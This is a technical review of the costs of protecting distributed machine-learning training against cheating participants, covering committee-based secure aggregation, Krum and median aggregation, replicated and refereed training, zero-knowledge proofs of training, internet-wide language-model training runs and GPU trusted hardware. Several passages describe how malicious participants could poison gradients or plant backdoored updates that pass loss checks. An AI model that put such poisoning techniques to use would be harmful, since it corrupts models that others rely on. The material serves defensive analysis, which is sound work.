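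The rule for assigning committees is weaker than the calculation above assumes. It sends user number $i$ to position $ai+b$, modulo the number of users, where $a$ and $b$ come from the public random number, and then cuts the positions into blocks. With ten users, $a=3$ and $b=4$, the first five positions go to users 2, 9, 6, 3 and 0. But if $a=1$, users with consecutive numbers stay together, and an attacker who registered 1,000 devices in a row would control about 22 whole committees. For 100,000 users, the rule allows 40,000 values of $a$, two of which keep consecutive users together. The attacker would therefore succeed on average at least once in 20,000 iterations, far more often than once in a trillion. A shuffle that makes every arrangement about equally likely would fix this.

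### What the checks add

Against malicious users and a malicious server, NOMAI adds three kinds of checks. The committees verify that the server gave all of them the same model, which stops the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. They also check that each user's gradient is within a norm bound and verify the shares passed between committees. If a check on the shares or the model fails, the protocol aborts. The share checks also require more packing, so with 100,000 users, committees for the digit network grow from 43 to 53 members.

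The next table shows the overhead per machine per iteration with a million users, 1% of them corrupt. Each cell gives the overhead in the honest-but-curious setting, then in the malicious setting.

| Network | Parameters | Computing time | Ratio | Data sent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 1,600 | 0.007 → 0.29 s | 40 | 1.4 → 40 MB | 30 |
| Digits | 500 | 0.34 → 0.69 s | 2.0 | 30 → 51 MB | 1.7 |
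| Small photographs | 1.07 million | 2.1 → 5.2 s | 2.5 | 84 → 472 MB | 5.6 |

Sun and colleagues summarise the overhead as 10 to 30 times for the tumour network, about 2 times for small image networks and 2 to 5 times for the largest. The tumour network's traffic increase is within that range, but its computing time rises by up to 40 times. With 1,000 users, the time ratios are 10 for the tumour network and 1.1 for the other two, because there are fewer committees to compare.

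The ratios differ mainly because the amount of training differs. Training takes 0.007 seconds for the tumour network and 0.34 seconds for the digit network, while the checks add 0.28 and 0.35 seconds. The digit network has fewer parameters, but it applies each filter at many positions in the image, so a parameter takes part in many multiplications, while the norm check uses its gradient only once. As image networks grow deeper and wider, the relative overhead of the checks falls.

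The million-parameter network has no filters, and checking its whole gradient would take much longer. The committees instead check a random projection that compresses the gradient to 10,000 numbers and roughly preserves its Euclidean norm. This is safe only if nobody knows the projection before the gradient is fixed. Otherwise, a malicious participant could add a large change that the projection turns into zeros.

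### What a cheat can still change

The malicious version is fast partly because it provides less than full malicious security. The committees compute the gradients with the honest-but-curious protocol and check only the result. Sun and colleagues reason that the server needs this check anyway, because users can submit harmful data. But a cheating committee member can add errors to other users' gradients during the computation, and these go undetected if the altered gradient stays within the norm bound.

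A single malicious user can tamper with everything their committee computes. If 1% of 100,000 users are malicious, about 41% of 53-member committees contain at least one of them, so 1,000 malicious users could alter the gradients of roughly 41,000 users. Under secure aggregation with a norm bound, they could choose only their own 1,000 updates.

The server makes this harder to exploit by keeping the bound secret and stopping if it sees too many rejections. The model is also hidden, so attackers cannot easily work out the most damaging direction the way the adaptive attackers in the SLVR tests did. They could still push the same few entries of every gradient by a modest amount, and the experiments do not show how much that would reduce accuracy.

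The formal definition of security also doesn't fully protect privacy if the server colludes with users. It lets the server set a separate norm bound for each committee, and lets the attacker add errors of any size to honest users' gradients. The server could set bounds that reject every gradient from outside Chloe's committee, while a colluding member pushes everyone else's gradient in her committee over the limit. The total would then be Chloe's gradient alone. ELSA prevents a similar attack by not releasing a sum of too few updates, and the committees could do the same.

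### How much faster than POSEIDON?

Sun and colleagues compare the honest-but-curious version of NOMAI with POSEIDON and report gains of 1,500 to 290,000 times. For the million-parameter network and a million users, they list 2.1 seconds for NOMAI and 86.4 hours for POSEIDON. Elsewhere they use 6,264 seconds, or 1.7 hours, as POSEIDON's computing time for the same network. Neither POSEIDON time was measured by Sav and colleagues, who timed at most 24 parties.

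For the small networks, Sun and colleagues list baseline times for POSEIDON that are much longer than its published times. They give 768 seconds per iteration for tumours and 516 for digits, and do not explain how they obtained these numbers. Sav and colleagues measured 0.9 and 5.3 seconds with ten parties, and their digit network was larger. Compared with the measured times, NOMAI is about 130 to 400 times faster for tumours and 15 to 25 times faster for digits. These ratios are rough because the networks and machines differ, and they understate NOMAI's lead because its iterations cover at least ten times as many training examples.

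### From a server to a phone

The computing times come from a 12-core Xeon processor with 125 GB of memory. A phone would take longer, but the connection is a bigger obstacle. In the malicious version with a million users, a committee member training the digit network computes for 0.7 seconds per iteration but sends 51 MB, which takes 51 seconds at 1 MB per second. That upload is about 25,000 times the 2 KB or so that a user would send for 500 parameters in trusted federated learning. For the million-parameter network, the upload grows about 110-fold to 472 MB, which takes almost eight minutes to send. Sun and colleagues list an upload of 5.5 KB for the digit network, but it applies only to users who serve on no committee, about 1,400 people when there are 100,000 users.

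The users' messages to one another pass through the server. With a million users, the server would have to receive about 50 TB per iteration for the 500-parameter network and send the same amount out. The times per machine don't account for this traffic.

An iteration for the digit network takes 36 rounds in the honest-but-curious version and 53 in the maliciously secure one. With a delay of 100 milliseconds per round and 100,000 users, Sun and colleagues estimate 3.9 and 5.8 seconds, excluding the time to send data. Sending the data at 1 MB per second raises the totals to about 33 and 53 seconds. If the server also waited 12 seconds per round for slow phones, as in the Armadillo simulations, the 53 rounds of the maliciously secure version would take more than ten minutes.

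The main experiments assume that every selected user stays online until the iteration ends. Committees can include reserve members to cover dropouts. In the honest-but-curious version, ten reserves per committee raise the computing time for the digit network by 32%. If 10% of the users drop out at random, about 34 of the 1,790 committees would still lose more than ten members. The malicious version needs twice as many reserves, and a single cheating user can make it abort by sending inconsistent shares.

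*FuSeFL* (2025) proposes smaller groups, in which as few as two users together train a secret-shared model on secret-shared data. It relies on a trusted server to mix the users into groups and on several other servers to average the results, so it needs the additional servers that NOMAI avoids.

The trained networks also have modest accuracy. In a simulation with a single committee of 11, Sun and colleagues' models recognised 92% of the digits, 63% of the house numbers and 52% of the small photographs. The models in the SLVR tests were 5 to 21 percentage points more accurate on such images, even under attack. Better accuracy would probably require larger networks, which take longer to train. Among the image networks that Sun and colleagues timed, computing time rose from 0.33 to 78.7 seconds per iteration as the size grew from 21,000 to 1.7 million parameters. Even for the digit network,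 if training took 1,000 iterations, as POSEIDON's did, a phone that took part in all of them would upload 51 GB, which takes 14 hours at 1 MB per second. Choosing different users for each iteration would spread that load, but the server would still have to relay all the traffic.

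## What does it cost to catch cheating when nothing has to be hidden?

Much of the overhead so far comes from checking numbers that must stay hidden, but some groups have no secrets to protect. A company that pays strangers to train a language model on public web pages can publish every update and only has to stop participants from corrupting the model. It can discard updates that look wrong, have several participants repeat the same work, or require each participant to prove that they did the work correctly. The overhead below is relative to the trusted setting, in which a server averages the updates it receives without checking them.

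### Ignoring outliers

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Eva train a model with two parameters, so each gradient is a pair of numbers. The four honest gradients add up to (12, 4), and their average is (3, 1). Eva wants to push the model the opposite way by making the average of all five gradients (−3, −1). She multiplies that target by five, subtracts the honest total and sends the result, (−27, −9).

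Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the gradients withstands even one such participant. Giving the five users different weights does not help, because Eva can adjust her number to match. The authors proposed a rule called Krum instead, which picks the gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly adapted version, which chooses gradient number

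$$k^* = \arg\min_{j} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_j} \lVert x_j - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_j$ contains the $n-f$ gradients nearest to $x_j$, including $x_j$ itself, and $f$ is the number of cheating users the rule must tolerate. With five users, one of them cheating, the server sums each gradient's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours.

| User | Gradient | Squared distances | Total |
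|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | 1, 2, 5 | 8 |
| Ben | (3, 2) | 1, 2, 5 | 8 |
| Chloe | (3, 1) | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| Dan | (4, 0) | 2, 5, 5 | 12 |
| Eva | (−27, −9) | 941, 1,000, 1,021 | 2,962 |

Chloe's gradient has the lowest total, so the server uses it and ignores the other four. Two simpler rules treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value, which gives (3, 1). The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives (2.67, 0.67). All three results are close to the honest average.

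Users send what they would send in the trusted setting, so only the server does more work. Krum compares every pair of gradients, and its running time grows as $O(n^2(d+\log n))$ for $n$ users and $d$ parameters. With 1,000 users and the 1.66-million-parameter network that McMahan and colleagues trained, the server compares 499,500 pairs, which takes about 830 billion subtractions and squarings. Averaging takes 1.7 billion additions. At 100 billion operations per second, Krum takes about 8 seconds and averaging takes 0.02. With ten hospitals, there are only 45 pairs, so Krum takes a few times as much work as averaging.

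The larger drawback is lost accuracy when users' data differ. Suppose Dan's data are genuine but unusual, so his gradient is (12, 0) instead of (4, 0). The honest average moves to (5, 1), but Krum, the median and the trimmed mean give the same results as before. They treat Dan's gradient the same way as Eva's, so the model hardly learns from his data.

*Fixing by Mixing* puts a limit on this error. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their own average, where

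$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is 8 and the spread is 17, so the squared error could reach 136, although the actual value is 4. With 100 users, $\kappa$ is 6.75 if 10 of them cheat and 18 if 40 do. If everyone's data come from the same source, larger batches shrink the spread and with it the error, but if the data differ, some spread remains however large the batches are. *Fixing by Mixing* addresses this by replacing each gradient with the average of its nearest neighbours before applying a rule such as Krum. Finding the neighbours requires the pairwise distances, as Krum does.

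Eva's attack was crude, but an attacker who stays close to the honest gradients can still push the model a little in every iteration, as the adaptive attackers did against norm bounds.

### Computing every gradient several times

If several machines compute the same gradient from the same data, the honest copies agree, so the server can take a majority vote. To tolerate $s$ cheating machines, it needs $2s+1$ copies, because with only $2s$ the cheating machines could all send the same false gradient and tie the vote. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that no scheme can always recover the exact sum of the gradients with fewer than $2s+1$ computations per gradient, however the machines encode their results.

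Suppose 33 machines have to compute 33 gradients in each iteration. In the trusted setting, each machine computes one. To tolerate one cheating machine, they form 11 groups of three. Every member of a group computes the same three gradients and sends their sum, and the server takes the majority result in each group. To tolerate five cheating machines, they form three groups of 11, and each machine computes 11 gradients, which raises the total from 33 to 363. The messages don't get longer, because each machine still sends one sum.

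Computing each gradient several times gives the same result as training without an attacker, which Krum and the median cannot guarantee. The amount of work depends on the number of cheating machines, not their share of the total. If 100 of 1,000 machines cheat, the system has to compute each gradient 201 times.

Chen and colleagues trained large image networks on 45 machines, five of which sent false gradients. They compared DRACO with plain averaging, which the attack ruins, and with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. The table shows the total time per iteration when the five machines send a constant.

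| Network | Averaging | DRACO | Geometric median | DRACO against averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30 s | 68 s | 254 s | 2.3 times |
| VGG-19 | 7.2 s | 19 s | 87 s | 2.6 times |
| AlexNet | 26 s | 46 s | 303 s | 1.8 times |

These factors are well below 11 because the machines spent most of each iteration sending data. Computation alone grew 10- to 13-fold (from 1.6 to 21 seconds for ResNet-152, for example). With a faster network, the total would come closer to 11 times the trusted time.

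The geometric median was slow because the server took 212 seconds to combine the ResNet-152 gradients, compared with 0.09 seconds for averaging. Even though all the machines drew on the same dataset, training with the geometric median also never reached 90% accuracy on a small-photograph task, while DRACO did.

DRACO requires machines to share their training data, so it suits a rented cluster but not hospitals that must keep their records in-house. Its vote also works only if honest machines compute exactly the same numbers.

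### Two trainers and a referee

If a referee can settle disagreements, one honest copy is enough, so tolerating $s$ cheats takes $s+1$ copies instead of the $2s+1$ needed for an honest majority. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their results differ, a referee, who may be the client, finds out which one is wrong without repeating the training.

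Suppose the job has 8,000 steps, and each trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, every 400 steps. When the final models differ, the trainers send the referee the hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The hashes agree up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200. Both trainers repeat those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They then repeat those 20 steps, saving a checkpoint after each one. This identifies the first step at which the trainers disagree, and each trainer has repeated only 420 steps, or 5.25% of the job.

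Recomputing a whole training step of a large model would still be too much for a small referee. The trainers therefore list the hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in the disputed step. The referee recomputes only the first operation where the trainers' inputs agree but their outputs do not. For language models, the largest operation can be broken down into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

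More checkpoints mean less repetition but more storage. For an 8-billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter, going from 20 checkpoints to 100 cuts the repeated share from about 5% to 1% and raises storage from 640 GB to 3.2 TB. These storage figures cover only the parameters. Adam, the standard training method, keeps two more numbers per parameter, and saving those as well triples the storage.

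If all the trainers cheat, the referee accepts a false result, and if they all report the same false result, nobody raises a dispute. The client therefore has to choose companies that are unlikely to collude. The referee also needs access to the training data.

### When honest machines disagree

Comparing hashes works only if honest trainers get exactly the same numbers, and different graphics processors often produce slightly different ones because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and the order of the additions depends on the chip's design. A tiny difference changes the whole hash, so two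 honest trainers would appear to disagree from the first step.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every chip do additions in the same order. This prevents some of the parallel work that makes the chips fast. The table compares RepOps with PyTorch at the same precision. The last column doubles the slowdown because two trainers each do the whole job.

| Job | Graphics processor | Slowdown for each trainer | Total computation for two trainers |
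|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 1.67 times | 3.3 times |
| Training Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 4.74 times | 9.5 times |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 4.12 times | 8.2 times |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 2.26 times | 4.5 times |

A dispute adds a few per cent. These totals are much smaller than the slowdowns of 40 times or more for training on secret shares, but they cover training on a single graphics processor with 32-bit numbers. Companies train large models on many processors, using faster 16-bit numbers. RepOps does not yet support training across several processors, and fewer chips follow a common standard for 16-bit arithmetic than for 32-bit.

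An earlier method by Srivastava and colleagues computes in higher precision and records how the first trainer rounded the numbers in borderline cases, so that an auditor can round them the same way. Training takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but training a model with 1.5 billion parameters produces 18 MB of rounding records per step, or 180 GB over 10,000 steps.

An auditor can also repeat only a random sample of the steps. If it checks 5% of them, a trainer who falsifies one step has a 95% chance of going undetected, while one who falsifies 100 steps has a 0.6% chance. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that commits to intermediate results while it fine-tunes a model and later repeats sampled parts in trusted hardware. The system slows training by 11% to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stores 179 to 304 GB of intermediate results for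 every 2,048 training examples.

### Proving that the training was correct

Checking a training step by repeating it requires the data and a similar machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes both requirements. The trainer commits to the data and the model, and proves that each new set of parameters follows from the last. The proof also hides the data, but most of the computation goes into showing that billions of multiplications are correct, so giving up secrecy would save little time.

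The trainer rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products, which the trainer proves correct with a version of the halving trick that Goyal and Song used for secret shares. For activation functions, the trainer shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table. The trainer must also commit to intermediate values. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, the software allocates about 2.9 TB of memory in total. The computation fits on a single card only because the software handles one layer at a time.

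*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves every iteration and merges each new proof with the previous ones, so the proof for a whole run is no longer than the proof for one iteration. Proving took 22 minutes per iteration for an image network with 10 million parameters and 16 images per iteration, though later papers report about 15 minutes. At 22 minutes per iteration, even a short run of 10,000 iterations would take 153 days. In tests by Wagh and colleagues, an ordinary processor trained a larger network on 128 images in 0.73 seconds, so Kaizen is more than 10,000 times slower per image than trusted training.

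*zkDL* (2023) takes less time per step than Kaizen. It proves each update of a network of the same size in less than a second, using a program written for graphics processors. The two results are hard to compare because the networks differ in other ways and Kaizen's time includes merging the proofs.

Newer systems prove only fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes a large model and trains a small add-on. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues later timed the same software, but the two teams share an author, Taotao Wang, so this was not an outside replication. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also merges the proofs of all the steps into one.

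| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full update | 10 million parameters | under 1 s | not given | not given |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every full update | 10 million | 22 min per update | 1.36 MB for the run | 0.1 s for the run |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step, one example | 13 billion | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 s |
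| Xia and colleagues, same software | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 s | not given | 40 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every LoRA step | not given | 17 to 31 s per step | 4.1 MB for the run | 0.2 s for the run |

Xia and colleagues report that the 253 seconds are 11,100 times the duration of the plain step. That would make the plain step 0.023 seconds long, but even at its theoretical top speed, the card they used needs at least 0.18 seconds for a forward and a backward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). If the proof covers the whole model, as Liao and colleagues describe, the slowdown is at most about 1,400 times. That agrees with the factor of about a thousand that Xia and colleagues give elsewhere.

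Verification took 40 seconds in the same test, while repeating the step on the same card would probably take less than a second. A checker who has such a card therefore gains nothing from a proof of a single step when nothing has to be hidden. Proofs become useful when one short proof covers a whole run. A laptop verified the final proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* in 0.18 seconds, so nobody needs to repeat the training. But producing the proofs for 10,000 steps at 17 seconds each takes about 47 hours on two to four large graphics processors.

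Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work of proving every iteration grows with the number of iterations, so they instead prove that the final model is close to the best possible one. This approach suits simple models with a single best answer, which deep neural networks generally lack.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished language model performs. The trainer commits to the model before an auditor picks the test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them, and then proves the model's score. On texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, not the complete protocol. The proof is much faster because it ignores the training, so it does not show who contributed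 what or whether the trainer followed the agreed method. A model with a backdoor can also score well on ordinary texts.

### Training with strangers over the internet

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on machines spread across the internet. INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters, up to 14 machines) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion parameters) admitted only approved participants, while two other runs let people join without approval.

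| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
| Participants | At least 70, with at most 20 per round | 330 machines over 40 days |
| Equipment | At least eight B200 processors each | Mostly consumer graphics cards |
| Main check | Effect of each update on the model's errors | Software check on joining |

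*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger run. Each participant trains alone for about 20 minutes, compresses its update by a factor of more than 146 and uploads it to storage that all the others can read. A separate program, the validator, then scores an update by measuring the model's loss (its prediction error) on a small batch of text before and after applying it. To save work, the validator tests only some participants in each round and keeps a running ranking. It also runs quick checks on everyone, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

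The same test catches participants who copy others instead of training. An update made from a participant's assigned texts should improve the model more on those texts than on others. If it helps more on random texts, the participant gets a negative score. Before averaging, the system also scales the updates to their median length, so that no participant can dominate with a very large update. This has the same purpose as a norm bound on hidden updates, but it needs no proof because everyone can see the updates.

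On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 16.9, so participants did about 1.4 times as much training as the model used. Some of that surplus is intentional, because the organisers want spare participants ready when others leave. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, which left the processors busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% in INTELLECT-1. The finished model answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests.

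Pluralis-8B relied less on checking results. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system built for it, in which each machine holds only a few layers and the data pass from machine to machine. A central service verifies the software package when a machine joins and requires a minimum connection speed. Only the operator, Pluralis, runs the first and last parts of the model. Only Pluralis's machines do the averaging, mainly because a contributor who disappeared halfway through would spoil the result.

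The averaging procedure excludes machines that are too slow but does not test whether the parameters it receives are plausible. It weights each machine by the number of examples processed, a count the machine keeps. A contributor who got altered software past the check could send false parameters and overstate this count to give them more weight. Krum or the median would offer some protection, but even honest contributors' parameters drift apart because the machines exchange only 5% of them at a time.

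Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per trillion calculations of available computing power, 63% of the rate in a data centre, so the same training took about 1.6 times as much computing power. The gap comes from slow connections, mixed hardware and machines joining and leaving, not from protection. If proving every step slowed training 1,000 times, the 40-day run would take about 110 years on the same hardware. Refereed re-execution would at least double the computation, and RepOps cannot yet handle participants who train on eight processors at once, as those in Covenant-72B did.

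Covenant-72B also relies on payment to discourage cheating. Participants earn tokens on the Bittensor blockchain according to their scores, so someone who submits useless updates earns less than an honest participant. This deters people who join for the money, but not someone willing to give up the reward to plant a backdoor. A backdoored update can pass the loss test if it also improves the model on ordinary text.

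## Does trusted hardware make protection cheaper?

The loss test in Covenant-72B can't show which program produced an update. Repeating the work or proving it correct would, but both add far more computation than most participants could handle. With trusted hardware, the participant's own processor signs a statement of what it is running. In the newest measurements, training on eight graphics processors (GPUs) with this protection took 1.1 to 1.24 times as long as in the trusted setting. However, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody tampers with the machine.

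### A signed statement

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts what the program writes to memory, and the keys stay inside the chip. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

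Suppose the two banks from earlier rent a cloud machine to train their fraud detector. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer built into the chip. This process, called remote attestation, lets each bank check that the hash matches that of the agreed training program before sending the key that decrypts its records. If the cloud company has altered the program, the hashes differ and neither bank sends its key.

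Trusted hardware protects against both snooping and cheating by a corrupt machine operator, so there is no honest-but-curious version with lower overhead to compare it with. The baseline for the training times below is the same kind of machine with protection off.

The program inside the environment computes on ordinary numbers, so it needs no triples, codes or hidden comparisons. Validating inputs is also easier, since a protected server can decrypt an update with a million entries and measure its length in milliseconds, while an ACORN-detect user needed 296 seconds to prove a bound on an update of that size. Poisoned data remain a problem, because the attested program will train on the stop signs with stickers as it would on any other images.

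Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how the protection extends to GPUs. Anyone who opens the case can reach the wires between the main processor and a GPU, so the main processor puts encrypted data in an unprotected area of memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the traffic between up to eight GPUs in one machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU signs its own report, and an NVIDIA service checks it together with the main processor's report.

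### Where the time goes

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares identical jobs run with protection on and off, on a machine with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so their figures are independent of NVIDIA, but the firm's name suggests that it may have an interest in the technology. Arithmetic inside a GPU took almost the same time either way, and the slowdown came from moving data off a chip.

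| What leaves the chip | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Command that starts one GPU operation | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Data from main processor to GPU | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |
| Summing numbers held by four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |
| Short message between two GPUs | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |

The slow copying from the main processor hardly affects language-model training, because 2,048 tokens occupy only 8 KB at four bytes each and the parameters stay on the GPUs. Traffic between GPUs matters much more, because eight GPUs sharing one model exchange intermediate results in every layer.

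| Model, on eight GPUs | Protection off | Protection on | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That is plausible for the 16-bit run, which slowed by 13%. Encryption makes each sum across GPUs take 19% longer, so these sums would have to take up about 70% of the training time. Encrypted traffic doesn't fully explain the 8-bit run, which slowed by more than the links did. Short messages, which take four times as long, may account for the rest, and so may the slower commands. The link test also used four GPUs instead of eight. Even without protection, the 8-bit format ran 4% slower than the 16-bit one, so it had no speed advantage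 here.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much larger slowdowns in an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not released software that let several protected GPUs train together, so they emulated it by writing the encryption as GPU programs, which they checked against one real H100, the generation before Blackwell. With four GPUs, training took 8.7 times as long on average as without protection. It took 3.3 times as long for ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million parameters, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion. With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and GPT-2-XL to 82.

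In these tests, every GPU holds a copy of the model, and the GPUs add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With $n$ GPUs this takes $2(n-1)$ steps, and in each step a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. That makes $4(n-1)$ operations, or 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. GPT-2-XL exchanges its gradient in 142 separate sums, so four GPUs need 1,704 operations each per iteration. Lee and colleagues then bundled the gradient into nine larger sums. Each took 1.6 times as long to protect, but the total encryption time fell by 90%, and GPT-2-XL ended up 3 times slower than without protection. (They also put the gain at 7.3 times, which would leave it 5.7 times slower, so the figures don't quite agree.)

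The gap between 1.13 and 41.6 has two main causes. Lee and colleagues ran the encryption as ordinary GPU code, whereas encryption reduces the link speed of Blackwell chips by only 10% to 18%. Lee and colleagues' GPT-2-XL test also gave each GPU a single example per iteration, so the GPUs did little computation relative to the 6 GB of gradients they exchanged. The newer figures are the better guide for one machine with eight current GPUs.

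Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines, where protection blocks the direct route from a GPU to the network card. Data therefore have to pass through the main processors at both ends, at about 10 GB/s per GPU at best. The gradients of a model with 41 billion parameters fill 82 GB at two bytes per parameter. Spread over eight GPUs, they would take roughly one second to send and another to receive in every exchange. This delay would matter little for Covenant-72B, whose participants exchange compressed updates about every 20 minutes.

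NVIDIA's own figures cover prediction, not training. Protection cut throughput by 1% to 7.5% for a model of 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra chips. Asad and Grunseid measured overheads of 1% to 3% for well-configured prediction and 30% to 40% with unadapted software. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, nine times as many as Asad and Grunseid tested.

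### Hardware inside an MPC protocol

Trusted hardware can also detect cheating in MPC while the secrets stay split between the parties. CrypTFlow, which Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2019, runs each party's part of an honest-but-curious protocol on hardware that signs every outgoing message. The signature certifies that the message follows from the protocol and the messages received so far, and it replaces the zero-knowledge proof that the 1987 method attaches to each message. With three parties, one of them corrupt, a prediction by an image network took about 30 seconds in the honest-but-curious setting and under two minutes in the malicious one, which is at most about four times as long.

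The hardware in CrypTFlow only has to guarantee that the computation is correct and keep the signing key secret. It doesn't have to hide a party's data shares from that party, which already holds them.

Huang, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware*, use hardware to speed up MPC. Their system, Stamp, gives each of three parties a small security chip, similar to those that protect passwords in laptops. The parties multiply matrices under MPC, and the chips compute the activation functions. They found that such steps take 15% of the time for an unprotected AlexNet prediction and 95% under MPC. With honest-but-curious parties, GPUs and a wide-area network, Stamp was 4 to 63 times as fast as Falcon and a similar system. Huang and colleagues report larger gains with a malicious party. Stamp provides security with abort if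 two of the three parties are honest, and it is designed for prediction.

The newest design of this kind, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, October 2026), starts from a technique that computes an activation function in one round. Suppose two servers hold shares of the hidden number 7, modulo 100. They add a random hidden mask, say 40, and reveal the sum, 47, to each other. A dealer who knows the mask has already given each server a key. The servers apply their keys to 47 and get 81 and 26, which are shares of 7, the correct ReLU output. If the hidden number were −5, they would reveal 35 and get shares of 0.

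Each key works only once, and a single prediction by the language model BERT-Base uses up 17.1 GB of them. An earlier design put a protected module next to the GPU in each server. The two modules share a secret and make the keys on the spot, so they replace the dealer. That design relied on both servers running the agreed software. Xue and colleagues also use the modules to check the computation. The modules attach authentication codes like those of SPDZ to the hidden numbers. They also copy whatever the server submits before drawing the random numbers for a check, which serves the same purpose as a commitment. No result leaves a module until the check has passed. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic but does not need to be trusted.

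| BERT-Base prediction, two servers | Time |
|---|---|
| Modules as dealer, honest-but-curious servers | 1.4 s |
| Modules as dealer and checker, one malicious server | 3.8 s |
| Outside dealer, one malicious server | 43.9 s |

Malicious security takes 2.7 times as long for BERT-Base and 2.5 to 3.5 times as long across the tests, mostly because each number carries three codes, which quadruples the matrix arithmetic. The modules are faster than an outside dealer mainly because the dealer needs 37.6 seconds to send the keys. Excluding that time, the modules are 1.6 times as fast. All these times come from a performance model calibrated on the earlier design, and none are for training.

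A module knows both the mask and the opened number, so it can work out the secret. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the keys therefore add no formal privacy, and that a module could compute the activation function directly in the same time. Privacy depends on the module, and their threat model excludes physical attacks on it.

### Who and what has to be trustworthy

The manufacturer builds in the signing keys and approves the chip's internal software, so a dishonest manufacturer, or one under government pressure, could make a false attestation look genuine. Anyone who relies on NVIDIA's attestation service also has to trust its list of approved software.

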